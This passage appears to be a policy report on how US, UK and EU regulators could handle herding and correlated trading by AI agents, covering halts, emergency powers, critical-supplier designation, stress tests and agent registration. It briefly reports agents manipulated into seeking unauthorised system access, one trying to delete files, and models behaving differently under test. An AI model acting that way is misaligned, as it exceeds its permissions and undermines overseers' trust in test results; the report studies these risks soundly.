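| US price bands for single securities | The same | The price reaches the edge of a band, usually 5% or 10% either side of its recent average | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
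| SEC emergency order | SEC | Sudden, excessive price swings that threaten orderly markets, or a substantial threat of them | Restrictions on trading for up to 10 business days, or 30 days in all if extended |
| CFTC emergency order | CFTC | A major disturbance that stops futures prices from reflecting supply and demand | Orders to an exchange to do what is needed to restore orderly trading |
| EU product intervention | The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators | A serious threat to investors, orderly markets or financial stability | Limits or bans on a product, activity or practice |
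| Emergency lending | Federal Reserve, with the Treasury secretary's approval | Unusual and exigent circumstances | Loans to a broad group of firms, including non-banks |
| Designation of a nonbank | Financial Stability Oversight Council | The company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability | Supervision by the Federal Reserve |
| US council's recommendation | The same | A financial activity could spread serious problems | The regulator concerned must act or explain within 90 days why it won't |
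| UK direction | Financial Policy Committee | A risk to the UK financial system | Orders to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or FCA to use certain tools |
| UK committee's recommendation | The same | The same | Advice to anyone; the PRA and FCA must comply or explain |
| UK critical third parties | The Treasury designates; the Bank of England, PRA and FCA oversee | A supplier's failure or disruption could threaten stability or confidence | Rules, demands for information and penalties |
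| EU critical suppliers | The three European Supervisory Authorities, including ESMA | Many financial firms depend on a supplier they could not easily replace | Inspections, recommendations and fines for not cooperating |

### Trading halts

On the day of the 2010 flash crash, the Dow fell just under 10%, too little to trigger the market-wide halts then in force. US exchanges later lowered the thresholds and added the price bands. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

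The price bands matter more for the 5,000 households whose agents sold $50 million of an exchange-traded fund within a minute. Most such funds have a 5% band. Once the price reached it, the exchanges would have blocked trades at lower prices and then paused trading for five minutes. The fall could still have reached 8% after the pause, but buyers would have had time to notice that the fund was cheap. A security with a 10% band could have fallen 8% without a pause.

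A pause does little good if every agent reads the same report again and reaches the same conclusion. Pauses can also cause confusion if they affect many securities at once. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US securities, mostly exchange-traded funds. Traders who could not see prices for some of the shares in a fund had trouble valuing the fund.

Trading halts can speed up selling. On 7 January 2016 Chinese shares fell 5%, triggering a 15-minute halt. When trading resumed, prices took only a minute or two to reach the 7% threshold that closed the market for the day. Many investors had apparently rushed to sell before the market shut. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. An AI agent that takes the threshold into account could join such a rush faster than any person.

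### Emergency orders

In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC temporarily banned short selling of 799 financial companies' shares. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less.) The ban applied to almost every investor and did not imply that short sellers had broken the law. Later research found that it made the shares harder to trade, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, said he would not do it again. In January 1980, the CFTC used its power to stop trading in several grain futures for two days after President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union.

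The SEC could probably use such an order to slow automated sales for a few days. The EU power may be a better fit because it covers a "practice" as well as a product. ESMA used it in 2018 to ban sales of binary options, a kind of bet on prices, to retail investors. A regulator might use the power to stop brokers from letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts, if it could show that this practice seriously threatened markets.

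### Central banks as lenders and buyers

The day after the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve announced it was ready to supply cash to the financial system, and it encouraged banks to keep lending to securities firms. A central bank can do this without knowing why traders are selling, so lending is useful against any kind of herding.

The Bank of England went further in 2022, when it intervened in the market for UK government bonds, known as gilts. Many British pension schemes had invested in funds that borrowed against gilts. When gilt prices fell sharply that September, the funds had to sell gilts to reduce their borrowing. Each fund was acting prudently, but together their sales pushed prices down further. The Bank stopped this cycle of falling prices and forced sales by promising to buy gilts, and it bought £19.3 billion of them in under three weeks.

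This power puts public money at risk and may encourage investors to expect a rescue. It also helps only the markets that a central bank chooses to protect. The Bank of England had a strong reason to save the gilt market because that market sets the government's borrowing costs. It would have much less reason to rescue the corporate bond held by the thousand bondholders.

### The US council and the UK committee

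The Financial Stability Oversight Council brings together the main US financial regulators under the Treasury secretary. It can place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but only if the company is "predominantly engaged in financial activities", meaning that these account for at least 85% of its revenue or assets. A company that sells AI models to every industry would be far below that threshold. A large firm whose only business is managing money through AI agents might qualify.

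The council has rarely used this power. It designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife in 2013 and 2014. A court cancelled MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had released the others by 2018. The council proposed new guidance on designations in 2026, and the asset manager BlackRock (2026) commented on the proposal in May.

The council's recommendations are more flexible because they can cover an activity across many firms. In 2012 it proposed recommending that the SEC reform money market funds. The council never finalised the recommendation, but the SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. The council could similarly ask the SEC or the banking agencies to set standards for firms' trading agents, but it could not address such a recommendation to households.

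The UK's Financial Policy Committee can give binding directions, but only using tools that Parliament has approved. These mainly concern how much capital banks hold and how much they lend on mortgages. The committee can use them to make banks better able to survive a crash, but not to tell anyone how to run an AI agent.

The committee's recommendations have a much wider reach. After the gilt crisis, it recommended that the Pensions Regulator set minimum resilience standards for the funds that pension schemes use. Many of those funds were based in Ireland and Luxembourg, so regulators there also had to act. The committee can also advise the Treasury to extend the regulatory perimeter. It could use this power to propose bringing companies that run agents under supervision, but ministers and Parliament would make the final decision.

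### Whether any model provider is a critical supplier

The UK and EU regimes for critical suppliers come closest to covering model providers, because they apply to companies outside finance. Under the UK test in HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the government considers how important a supplier's services are and how many financial firms use them. It does not need evidence that the supplier has done anything wrong.

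The first four UK designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Five more followed on 17 November, including the payment companies Bottomline and Form3 and the financial technology firm Broadridge (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies designated under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), including IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the same four cloud businesses.

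Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that specialises in AI models. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, so some model providers belong to designated groups. Regulators oversee only these groups' systemic services to finance, and the public announcements don't say whether those services include access to AI models.

Pressure to go further is growing. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that European Central Bank research found a shared technology can expose institutions to the same risks even if they use it for different tasks. Regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that DORA could eventually cover specialist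 AI companies, according to *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026). *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives a similar account.

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes. The Treasury generally expects to take about six months to decide on a recommendation from the regulators, so it is unlikely to meet that deadline for an AI developer it was not already considering in the summer.

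Designation may also do less about correlated behaviour than its supporters hope. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight is limited to the resilience of the supplier's services to UK financial firms. A day-long model outage is clearly a resilience problem, and a faulty update that makes the model's answers worse might be one too. But if a model works perfectly and leads a hundred banks to sell the same bond, the service has not failed or been disrupted, so this oversight may not cover it.

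BlackRock, which is designated under the UK regime, runs Aladdin, a platform that many institutions use to manage their investments. Critics have long worried that Aladdin's users may respond to risk in the same way. The regime is designed to keep such a service running, not to make its users trade differently.

The power to demand information could be more useful. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that regulators can gather information about the systemic services a designated company provides. They could ask a designated model provider which financial firms use its model to trade or lend, and how it tests updates. EU supervisors can also demand records and inspect premises, but their recommendations do not bind suppliers directly. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the EU's list of critical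 third parties includes some companies' European subsidiaries, and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

### High prices without a financial crisis

The powers in the table are meant for financial markets and the financial system, so they would not help drivers who pay too much because two petrol stations' agents avoid a price war. In the UK, the CMA has a separate power to investigate a whole market and order changes if features of that market harm competition, even if no seller has broken the law.

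Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, did this in the cement industry. In January 2014 it concluded that the largest producers were coordinating in a way that kept prices high, although it found no explicit agreement. It ordered one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant so that a new competitor could enter the market.

The CMA could use the same power to change what data pricing agents receive or how fast they respond. An investigation can take 18 months, but that delay matters less for an overcharge that lasts years than for a crash that lasts minutes. The power might not help the applicant whom three lenders refuse, because rival lenders that use the same model may not harm competition if their lending decisions are accurate.

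### Speed

Price bands can stop a sell-off within seconds because software applies them. The other powers are slower because people have to decide to use them. In 2022 the gilt market began to fall sharply on a Friday, and the Bank of England started buying gilts the following Wednesday. That was quick for a central bank, but thousands of agents could have finished selling on the first morning.

At the Sintra conference, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund urged authorities to pay close attention to speed. In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) noted that AI shortens the time between information, decision and action, which may make markets work more efficiently in normal times but worse under stress. Generative AI also lets firms develop and test new trading strategies faster, so a rule that suits current agents may be a poor fit for those in use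 a year later.

Slow powers are still useful before a crisis, because extra capital or an agreement to lend can be in place years before any agent sells. But deciding how much of either a bank needs requires some idea of how the agents will behave.

### Knowing which agents are acting

Regulators can stop trading without knowing who is selling, but they need to know who is selling to fix the cause. After the 2010 crash, the SEC required the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks orders across US share and options markets. Brokers have until the next morning to report to it. It was designed to identify accounts and orders, not the AI model that chose a trade.

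EU rules come closer. When an investment firm's algorithm makes a trading decision, the firm's report to the regulator must include a code for that algorithm. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two firms that use the same language model would report different codes. If a customer's own agent makes the decision, the report would normally show the customer as the decision-maker.

Adrian warned that agents' strategies may change rapidly and that their interactions may be hard to monitor in real time. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). Regulators are improving their tools, and agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications (Davis, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market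 supervision*, 2026). These tools may show sooner that many accounts are selling together, but they can't reliably identify a shared model if nobody has recorded which model each account uses.

### Markets without a central exchange

Adrian also said that fast, automated trading may spread from shares and currencies to assets that trade less often. Many of these have no central exchange, so buyers and sellers deal with one another directly or through a dealer. He said that circuit breakers and kill switches, which shut down a trading program, may work less well in such markets.

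The thousand bondholders are in this position. Most corporate bonds trade through dealers, and no automatic price band stops trading in a bond whose price has halved. The SEC can suspend trading by order, but its staff would first have to notice the fall and decide that a suspension was justified, and by then the agents would have sold. A suspension could also hurt the pension fund, which needed to raise cash that day and would have been unable to sell at any price.

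The gilt crisis happened in a similar market. No exchange could pause all gilt trading, and the funds would still have needed cash during a pause. In a market like that, the only quick remedy may be for a central bank to buy or lend.

### Households and model providers

Some of these powers apply to households even though households are outside the regulatory perimeter. A trading halt stops a retail customer's agent as well as a bank's, and the 2008 ban on short selling applied to ordinary investors too. These powers work because they control the market instead of each person in it. Deposits are not traded on a market, so a regulator who wanted to slow withdrawals would have to act through the banks.

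Model providers are a bigger problem. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should extend to the AI supply chain because much of the knowledge and control lies there. They also think that checking firms' conduct afterwards becomes an ineffective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that many jurisdictions lack protocols for managing the development and deployment of the most advanced models. The letter focused more on cyberattacks than on herding.

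The critical-supplier regimes would only partly solve this. If the UK designated a model provider, the regulators would oversee only the services it sells to financial firms. If households used the same model through a consumer app to manage their savings, that service would fall outside the regime, however much money the agents moved.

### The model-risk guidance of April 2026

Banks are regulated, but US supervisors have left their use of AI agents out of important guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a quantitative model is wrong or the bank misuses it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on this risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

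The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. They can still object if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026).

Two American Banker articles interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that it leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. The second reading is closer to the agencies' stated reason, but it gives banks no more help with how to test an agent.

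Including agents in the guidance would not by itself have prevented herding, because such guidance is about whether a model works for the bank that uses it. But under the 2011 guidance, supervisors expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models. If banks also listed their agents and the AI models behind them, supervisors could compare the lists and see how many banks depended on the same model.

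The agencies said they would ask "in the near future" for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Five months later, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

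## Proposals for closing the gaps

Circuit breakers and emergency loans take effect once a crisis has begun. Most proposals that apply across markets are meant to work earlier, by finding out how agents would behave together, changing what they do, or recording who runs them. Few had become law by December 2026.

### Stress tests with AI agents

The proposal with the most official support is AI-specific stress testing. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run such tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks triggered by automated systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand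 the systems they oversee. The committee can't impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW notes in *AI in financial services*.

An ordinary stress test shows whether one bank would survive a given shock. A regulator has to add up many firms' reactions to detect correlated behaviour. The Bank of England did this with human decision-makers in an exercise that ended in November 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock, worked out the combined effect, and asked them again. It found that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no fund could have learned from its own plans.

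A test with agents could follow the same steps. Suppose 20 funds each hold $200 million of one company's bonds, and each runs its agent on the same invented news. Every agent tries to sell a quarter of its holding, or $50 million, which its fund had assumed dealers would easily buy. The orders total $1 billion, but dealers can take only $300 million that day. The regulator then gives the agents the resulting lower price and sees whether they sell more or start to buy. This would close a gap in the existing rules on trading algorithms, under which each firm has to guess what other firms' software will do.

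In its April reply, the Bank of England agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise the one the committee wanted. It was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and core financial markets, and would use the results in its wider stress tests. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. Its separate work on simulated trading agents continues in Project Logos. According to Insurance Journal, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", and she was more critical of the Treasury.

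The simulations come closest to the committee's request, but they use agents built by researchers rather than the ones firms trade with. The Bank does not appear to have announced a test in which firms run their own agents on a common scenario. It would need little new law to hold one, because the Prudential Regulation Authority can already require banks to take part in stress tests, although many of the funds in the 2024 exercise were volunteers. A regulator could not require households to take part, but it could subscribe to the most popular consumer agents and run thousands of copies with invented savings and instructions.

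The main danger of testing is false comfort, because a test can reveal a likely crash but can't rule one out. Identical copies of one model disagreed in the European Central Bank experiment, and a provider may update its model a week after the test. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

### Switching off a faulty model

In her Sintra speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Trading firms must already be able to cancel all their orders at once, and exchanges can halt trading in a share or a whole market. A switch that stopped only one model would be more precise. Exchanges could reject every order from that model, or its provider could stop it from trading.

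Both versions require information and powers that authorities mostly lack. An exchange can reject a model's orders only if they are labeled with the model's name. A regulator would also need authority over the provider, which it has only if the provider is a designated critical supplier, and perhaps not even then.

Switching off the model could also worsen a sell-off. Suppose investors want to sell $100 million of a share and buy $60 million of it within a minute. If agents on the faulty model placed $70 million of the sell orders and $40 million of the buy orders, removing them would leave $30 million of sell orders and $20 million of buy orders, cutting the excess selling from $40 million to $10 million. If the agents instead placed $40 million of the sell orders and $50 million of the buy orders, removing them would leave $60 million of sell orders and $10 million of buy orders, raising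 the excess to $50 million. Whoever controls the switch would have to know within seconds which case applies.

It is also unclear when a model counts as faulty. A model that leads everyone to sell on false news has a fault, but the thousand bondholders' agents read real news and followed sensible limits. A kill switch is better suited to stopping a faulty update than to stopping agents that sell together for good reasons.

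### Agents that consider the market

Breeden and the Bank also want to explore whether agents' objective functions, the scores they are designed to maximise, could take account of public policy. For example, a trading agent could be scored on its owner's profit minus a penalty for disrupting the market, so that it would sell more slowly when many others were selling.

If the thousand bondholders all sell within a second, the price falls from 100 to 50 and they receive about 75 on average. Suppose that spreading their sales over a day would give buyers time to arrive, so that the price would fall only to 90 and they would receive 95 on average. Everyone is better off if all the agents are patient. But an owner whose agent sells at once while the other 999 wait gets nearly 100. Every owner therefore has a reason to remove the penalty from their own agent, and if they all do, they again receive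 about 75 on average.

The penalty would therefore have to be compulsory, which means legislation or at least conduct rules for the companies that supply agents. It would also need careful design, because agents that all wait exactly an hour will all sell an hour later. If a thousand agents each waited a random time of up to an hour, about 17 would sell per minute instead of all thousand in one second. The total sold would not change, and users whose agents drew a long wait would probably get a worse price through no fault of their own.

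For now, this is a research question, and Fish and colleagues' pricing experiments are a reminder that new instructions can have unexpected effects.

### A duty of loyalty to the user

Mark Warner, a Democratic US senator, proposed nearly the opposite in June 2026. He said AI agents, especially in finance, should owe their users a duty of loyalty, as trustees and other fiduciaries do. He also urged the Treasury to bring together companies, banks and the public to develop rules for agents.

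A duty of loyalty would deal with agents that secretly serve someone else. A shopping agent could not favour a shop that pays its maker, and a savings agent could not pass over a better account because the bank offers no commission. Investment advisers in the US already owe their clients such a duty. Congress would probably have to extend it to other companies. The duty would have to fall on a company because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages.

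But loyal agents can still all join a bank run, because withdrawing early is the best thing an agent can do for an uninsured customer. A duty of loyalty might also forbid the restraint Breeden has in mind, because an agent that waits gets its customer 95 instead of 100. Under a strict version of the duty, the customer could sue over the difference.

Legislators could resolve the conflict by making loyalty subject to market rules. Lawyers, for example, owe loyalty to their clients but may not mislead a court, even when a lie would win the case. A company that supplies agents could likewise serve its customers as well as possible within limits on how fast any agent may sell or withdraw. Those limits, rather than the duty of loyalty, would then serve to prevent herding.

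A bill that Warner introduced with the Republican senator John Kennedy in December 2023 came closer to addressing correlated behaviour. It would have required the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for gaps in the rules on AI's risks to market stability, including errors that could set off a flash crash. Congress did not pass it.

### The SEC's withdrawn proposal

US regulators have tried once to write a broad rule on AI in investing. On 17 July 2023 Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, warned in a speech that AI could encourage herding if many investors took the same signal from one model or data supplier. Nine days later, the SEC voted three to two to propose a rule on predictive data analytics, but it dealt with a different problem from herding.

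The rule would have covered brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or steer investors' behaviour. A firm would have had to check whether the technology placed the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. If it did, the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effects, not just disclose it. The SEC had in mind cases such as an app whose algorithm nudges customers to trade more often because the broker earns money on each trade.

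Critics objected mainly to the definition of the technology, which was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that forecasts returns. They also asked why firms could not address conflicts by disclosing them, as securities law usually allows. The two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the proposal. Gensler left in January 2025, and on 12 June the SEC under Paul Atkins withdrew the rule along with 13 others. It said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to return to any of the subjects.

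The SEC had clear authority over conflicts of interest between brokers and their customers, and it knew whom to regulate. Herding involves no such conflict, and no one is obviously at fault, which may be why Gensler's warning about it never became a rule. If the SEC revisited its proposal on these conflicts, as Foster and Sherman have asked, it would need to add a section on agents that act alike.

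### Registering agents

Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics professor, proposes in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) that governments treat agents more like workers and companies. She points out that a worker has to prove their identity and a company has to register a name, an address and someone who can be sued, but an AI agent can start doing business without any of this. She would require agents that take part in transactions to register, and anyone who deals with an agent to verify its registration.

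She suggests two ways to make someone answer for a registered agent. The law could require a named person or business to accept responsibility for the agent, and require their identity to be disclosed in every transaction. It could also make the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with enough assets to pay damages. Before that, she would have governments register the most powerful AI models, because only the companies that build them know how soon agents will be in wide use.

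Financial regulators have done something similar with firms. They struggled during the 2008 crisis to work out who owed what to whom, so they created a 20-character code for every company and fund that trades. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to get this code from a company or fund before trading for it. Hadfield's duty to verify an agent would work in much the same way.

Registering agents would help most when an agent has broken a rule and nobody can find its owner. In the bond sell-off, registration would identify the thousand owners, but none of them did anything wrong. Making the agents legal persons would not help the pension fund either, because each agent made one lawful sale and would be no easier to sue than its owner.

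The register would be much more useful for detecting correlated behaviour if it also recorded which model and version each agent runs on. A regulator could then see, for example, that 60% of the agents selling a bond share a model, or that a tenth of a bank's deposits depend on one provider's next update. This would add to Hadfield's proposal, which is about identity and accountability. It would mean updating the register every time an agent changed models, and some agents switch models within a single task.

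Registration would also be hard to enforce, because someone who runs a free model at home could choose not to register. Hadfield accepts that the law would have to decide what counts as one agent when software can copy itself, and compares this to the artificial boundaries the law already draws around companies. The scheme would need legislation, and none of the three jurisdictions appears to have adopted a general register of agents.

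### Duties on model providers

A model provider is often the only company that could notice a change in behaviour across thousands of agents. The law could require the provider to test how copies of its model behave together, warn financial customers before an update, and release the update in stages.

Staged release is the cheapest of these proposals. Suppose the provider whose model sent a million customers to buy the same disappointing vacuum cleaner had first updated the agents of only 5% of them. If it had noticed the problem before going further, at most 50,000 customers would have lost $20 each, a total of $1 million instead of $20 million. It could also have compared customers whose agents had the update with those whose agents did not, which is impossible once every agent has it. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence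 (AI)* (2026) notes that suppliers sometimes change the models behind their systems without adequate notice, so financial firms may not know about an update.

Providers already have some legal duties, but these are meant for other dangers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act's code of practice names four that providers must always consider: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other risks, and a conscientious provider could include herding in financial markets.

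California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, but only if the model helped to create weapons of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without real human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. It would not cover agents that caused losses that large by lawfully selling shares.

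In the UK, the Treasury Committee proposed designating the major AI providers as critical suppliers. The Mills Review, published as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), recommends more system-wide oversight of shared models. According to the law firm Freshfields in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), it also recommends that the FCA start a review of the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. That would mean between October 2026 and January 2027. The perimeter review would examine how people use general-purpose AI for savings, pensions and debts. Freshfields also reports that Mills wants the FCA to consider asking the government for stronger powers under the critical-supplier regime. The decision belongs to the FCA's board and executives.

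Providers can reasonably object that they would have to inspect private transactions to find out what their customers' agents own. Duties would also fall unevenly, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download can't recall it, update it in stages or see who uses it.

### Limiting how many agents share a model

If monoculture is the cause, a regulator could cap the share of trading or lending that runs on one model. Or it could give firms a reason to choose a less popular model, for example by requiring banks that use the dominant one to hold a little more capital. Bank supervisors already set a similar limit on loans. A bank may not normally lend more than a quarter of its core capital to one borrower or group.

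The earlier example of correlated decisions gives an idea of the benefit. In it, shared circumstances gave any two agents a correlation of 0.1, and a shared model added 0.2, so:

**Average correlation = 0.1 + 0.2 × (chance that two agents share a model)**

If one model runs 70% of agents and three others run 10% each, the chance that two randomly chosen agents share a model is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, and the average correlation between agents' decisions is 0.204. Capping the largest model's share at 40%, with the other three at 20% each, lowers the chance to 0.28 and the correlation to 0.156. With many agents, the cap reduces the variance of their average decision by about a quarter, but the standard deviation by only about an eighth.

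Even this gain depends on the models being different, which the experiment by Ross and colleagues leaves uncertain. If capable models agree because they are capable, a cap would reduce the quality of decisions more than it reduced the correlation between them. Firms could also comply in name only, by buying two products that run on the same model.

The better argument for a cap is that it would limit the damage from a faulty update, which normally affects one provider's models. Banking supervisors could probably impose a capital charge under their existing powers, but a cap on consumer agents would need legislation. No authority in the US, UK or EU appears to have formally proposed either measure. Some researchers also favor rewarding variety among pricing algorithms, for different reasons.

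### Reporting incidents that involve several agents

Regulators learn from accidents only if someone reports them. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this duty in September 2025 and took comments on them until November.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) write in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidelines assume an incident is a single event caused by one system. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact. They give the 2010 flash crash and German petrol prices as examples of harm from systems reacting to one another. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between AI systems and harm that builds up over many small events.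 They also want confidential channels for users, researchers and charities to report incidents, because each provider may see only part of the problem.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so the Commission could probably include interactions between agents without amending the law. But the duty to report incidents applies only to systems on the Act's high-risk list. In finance, that list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance. It does not include AI that trades, moves deposits or shops, so the duty would not cover a sell-off by agents, however the Commission worded its guidelines.

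If all three lenders refuse the same applicant, none of them would see an incident to report, because each lender's own error rate would look normal. A debt charity that met dozens of such applicants would be far more likely to notice, which is a good reason to let outsiders report incidents. Anyone may already complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act, but in this case the charity would have no breach to report.

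The draft guidelines may also take effect later than their critics expected. Fernández Ashman and colleagues wrote in January that they would take effect in August 2026, but the Commission had already proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027.

### Regulators' own agents

Supervisors could also use AI agents to watch for correlated behaviour. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in a June speech that the regulator is exploring the use of agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). Mills goes further and recommends an "Agentic Supervisory Model", which would search for patterns across firms that no single firm can see. Breeden has suggested a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system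 on which authorities could test shocks.

This would need little new authority, as long as regulators use data they already collect. What their agents look for matters more. Rathi aims to tackle market abuse faster, but software that looks for deception would miss 5,000 households that honestly sold the same fund. The same records would show thousands of accounts selling within a minute, but the agent would report this only if someone had set it to report such patterns even when nobody has broken a rule.

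A monitoring agent might also miss the same problems as the agents it watches if it runs on the same model. It may read the same false report, conclude that selling is sensible and raise no alarm. A regulator can reduce this risk by using a different model or by relying on simple counts of who is selling what. Even an immediate warning is of limited use if the committee that has to act on it takes days to do so.

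### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body, ran the widest-ranging formal exercise of 2026. On 10 June it opened a consultation on 12 practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Four cover governance of the whole organisation, and eight cover the life of each AI system, from selection to supervision. Comments closed on 22 July, and the FSB published the final version on 15 October.

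The consultation document warned that reliance on common models, data or infrastructure could lead to correlated behaviour and herding, which could worsen market stress and shortages of cash. It also recognised that several agents may interact in unforeseen ways. But the practices are addressed to individual institutions. Judging by the list in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practice closest to addressing correlated behaviour is the twelfth, on dependence on outside suppliers. A bank could follow all 12 without learning how its agents would behave alongside those of other firms.

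After the consultation, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped a guideline to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead told firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT describes an FSB case study that supports this warning. In tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete files.

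Approval triggers might reduce herding more than the FSB intended. If each of the thousand bondholders had to approve the sale, some would answer within a minute, some hours later and some not at all, so the sales would not all happen at once. But the FSB had warned in June that people can't realistically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. A customer who receives 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

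The practices are voluntary, and the FSB can't make them binding. National regulators can still turn them into supervisory expectations, and much international financial guidance eventually takes effect this way.

### The case against new rules

Many of those who would have to write or follow new rules doubt that the rules are needed. In its reply to the Treasury Committee, the UK Treasury said that existing rules already require regulated firms to manage technology risks, including those from AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Mills found that the firms and other groups he consulted wanted clearer guidance on the current system, not a different one. Technology-neutral rules also last longer. A rule about "AI agents" invites arguments over what counts as one, much as the SEC's proposal led to arguments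 about spreadsheets.

A duty to manage risk works well for badly tested agents because it applies whatever technology a firm uses, but it works less well for correlated behaviour, which no firm can manage alone.

Rules can also reduce the benefits of agents to consumers. Mills reports that people in the UK keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If agents moved all of it and earned savers an extra two percentage points, the savers would gain £6 billion a year. A limit on how fast agents can move deposits would protect banks partly by delaying that gain. Often the same behaviour both helps savers and alarms supervisors, so a rule can't easily prevent the harm without also reducing the benefit.

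Others think it is too early for new rules. Few firms give their agents broad autonomy, and in April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had seen no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system. Rules written for today's agents could also entrench the wrong design. But waiting is risky too, because legislation is slow. Rathi said it will "never keep up" with AI, and that buy-now-pay-later lending took about six years to come under the FCA's supervision. He wants the FCA to act before legislation arrives and to use its system-wide powers, mainly under competition and consumer law, regularly instead of only in exceptional cases. That could work for overpriced products, but the powers he named are too slow to stop a run.

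One objection to mandatory controls is that they could themselves make agents act alike. Suppose regulators tell 50 trading firms to stop their agents and seek human approval whenever a share falls 5%. If those agents normally supply half the buying, that half will disappear at once, just when sellers need it. This would happen even though every firm followed the rule and none chose the outcome.

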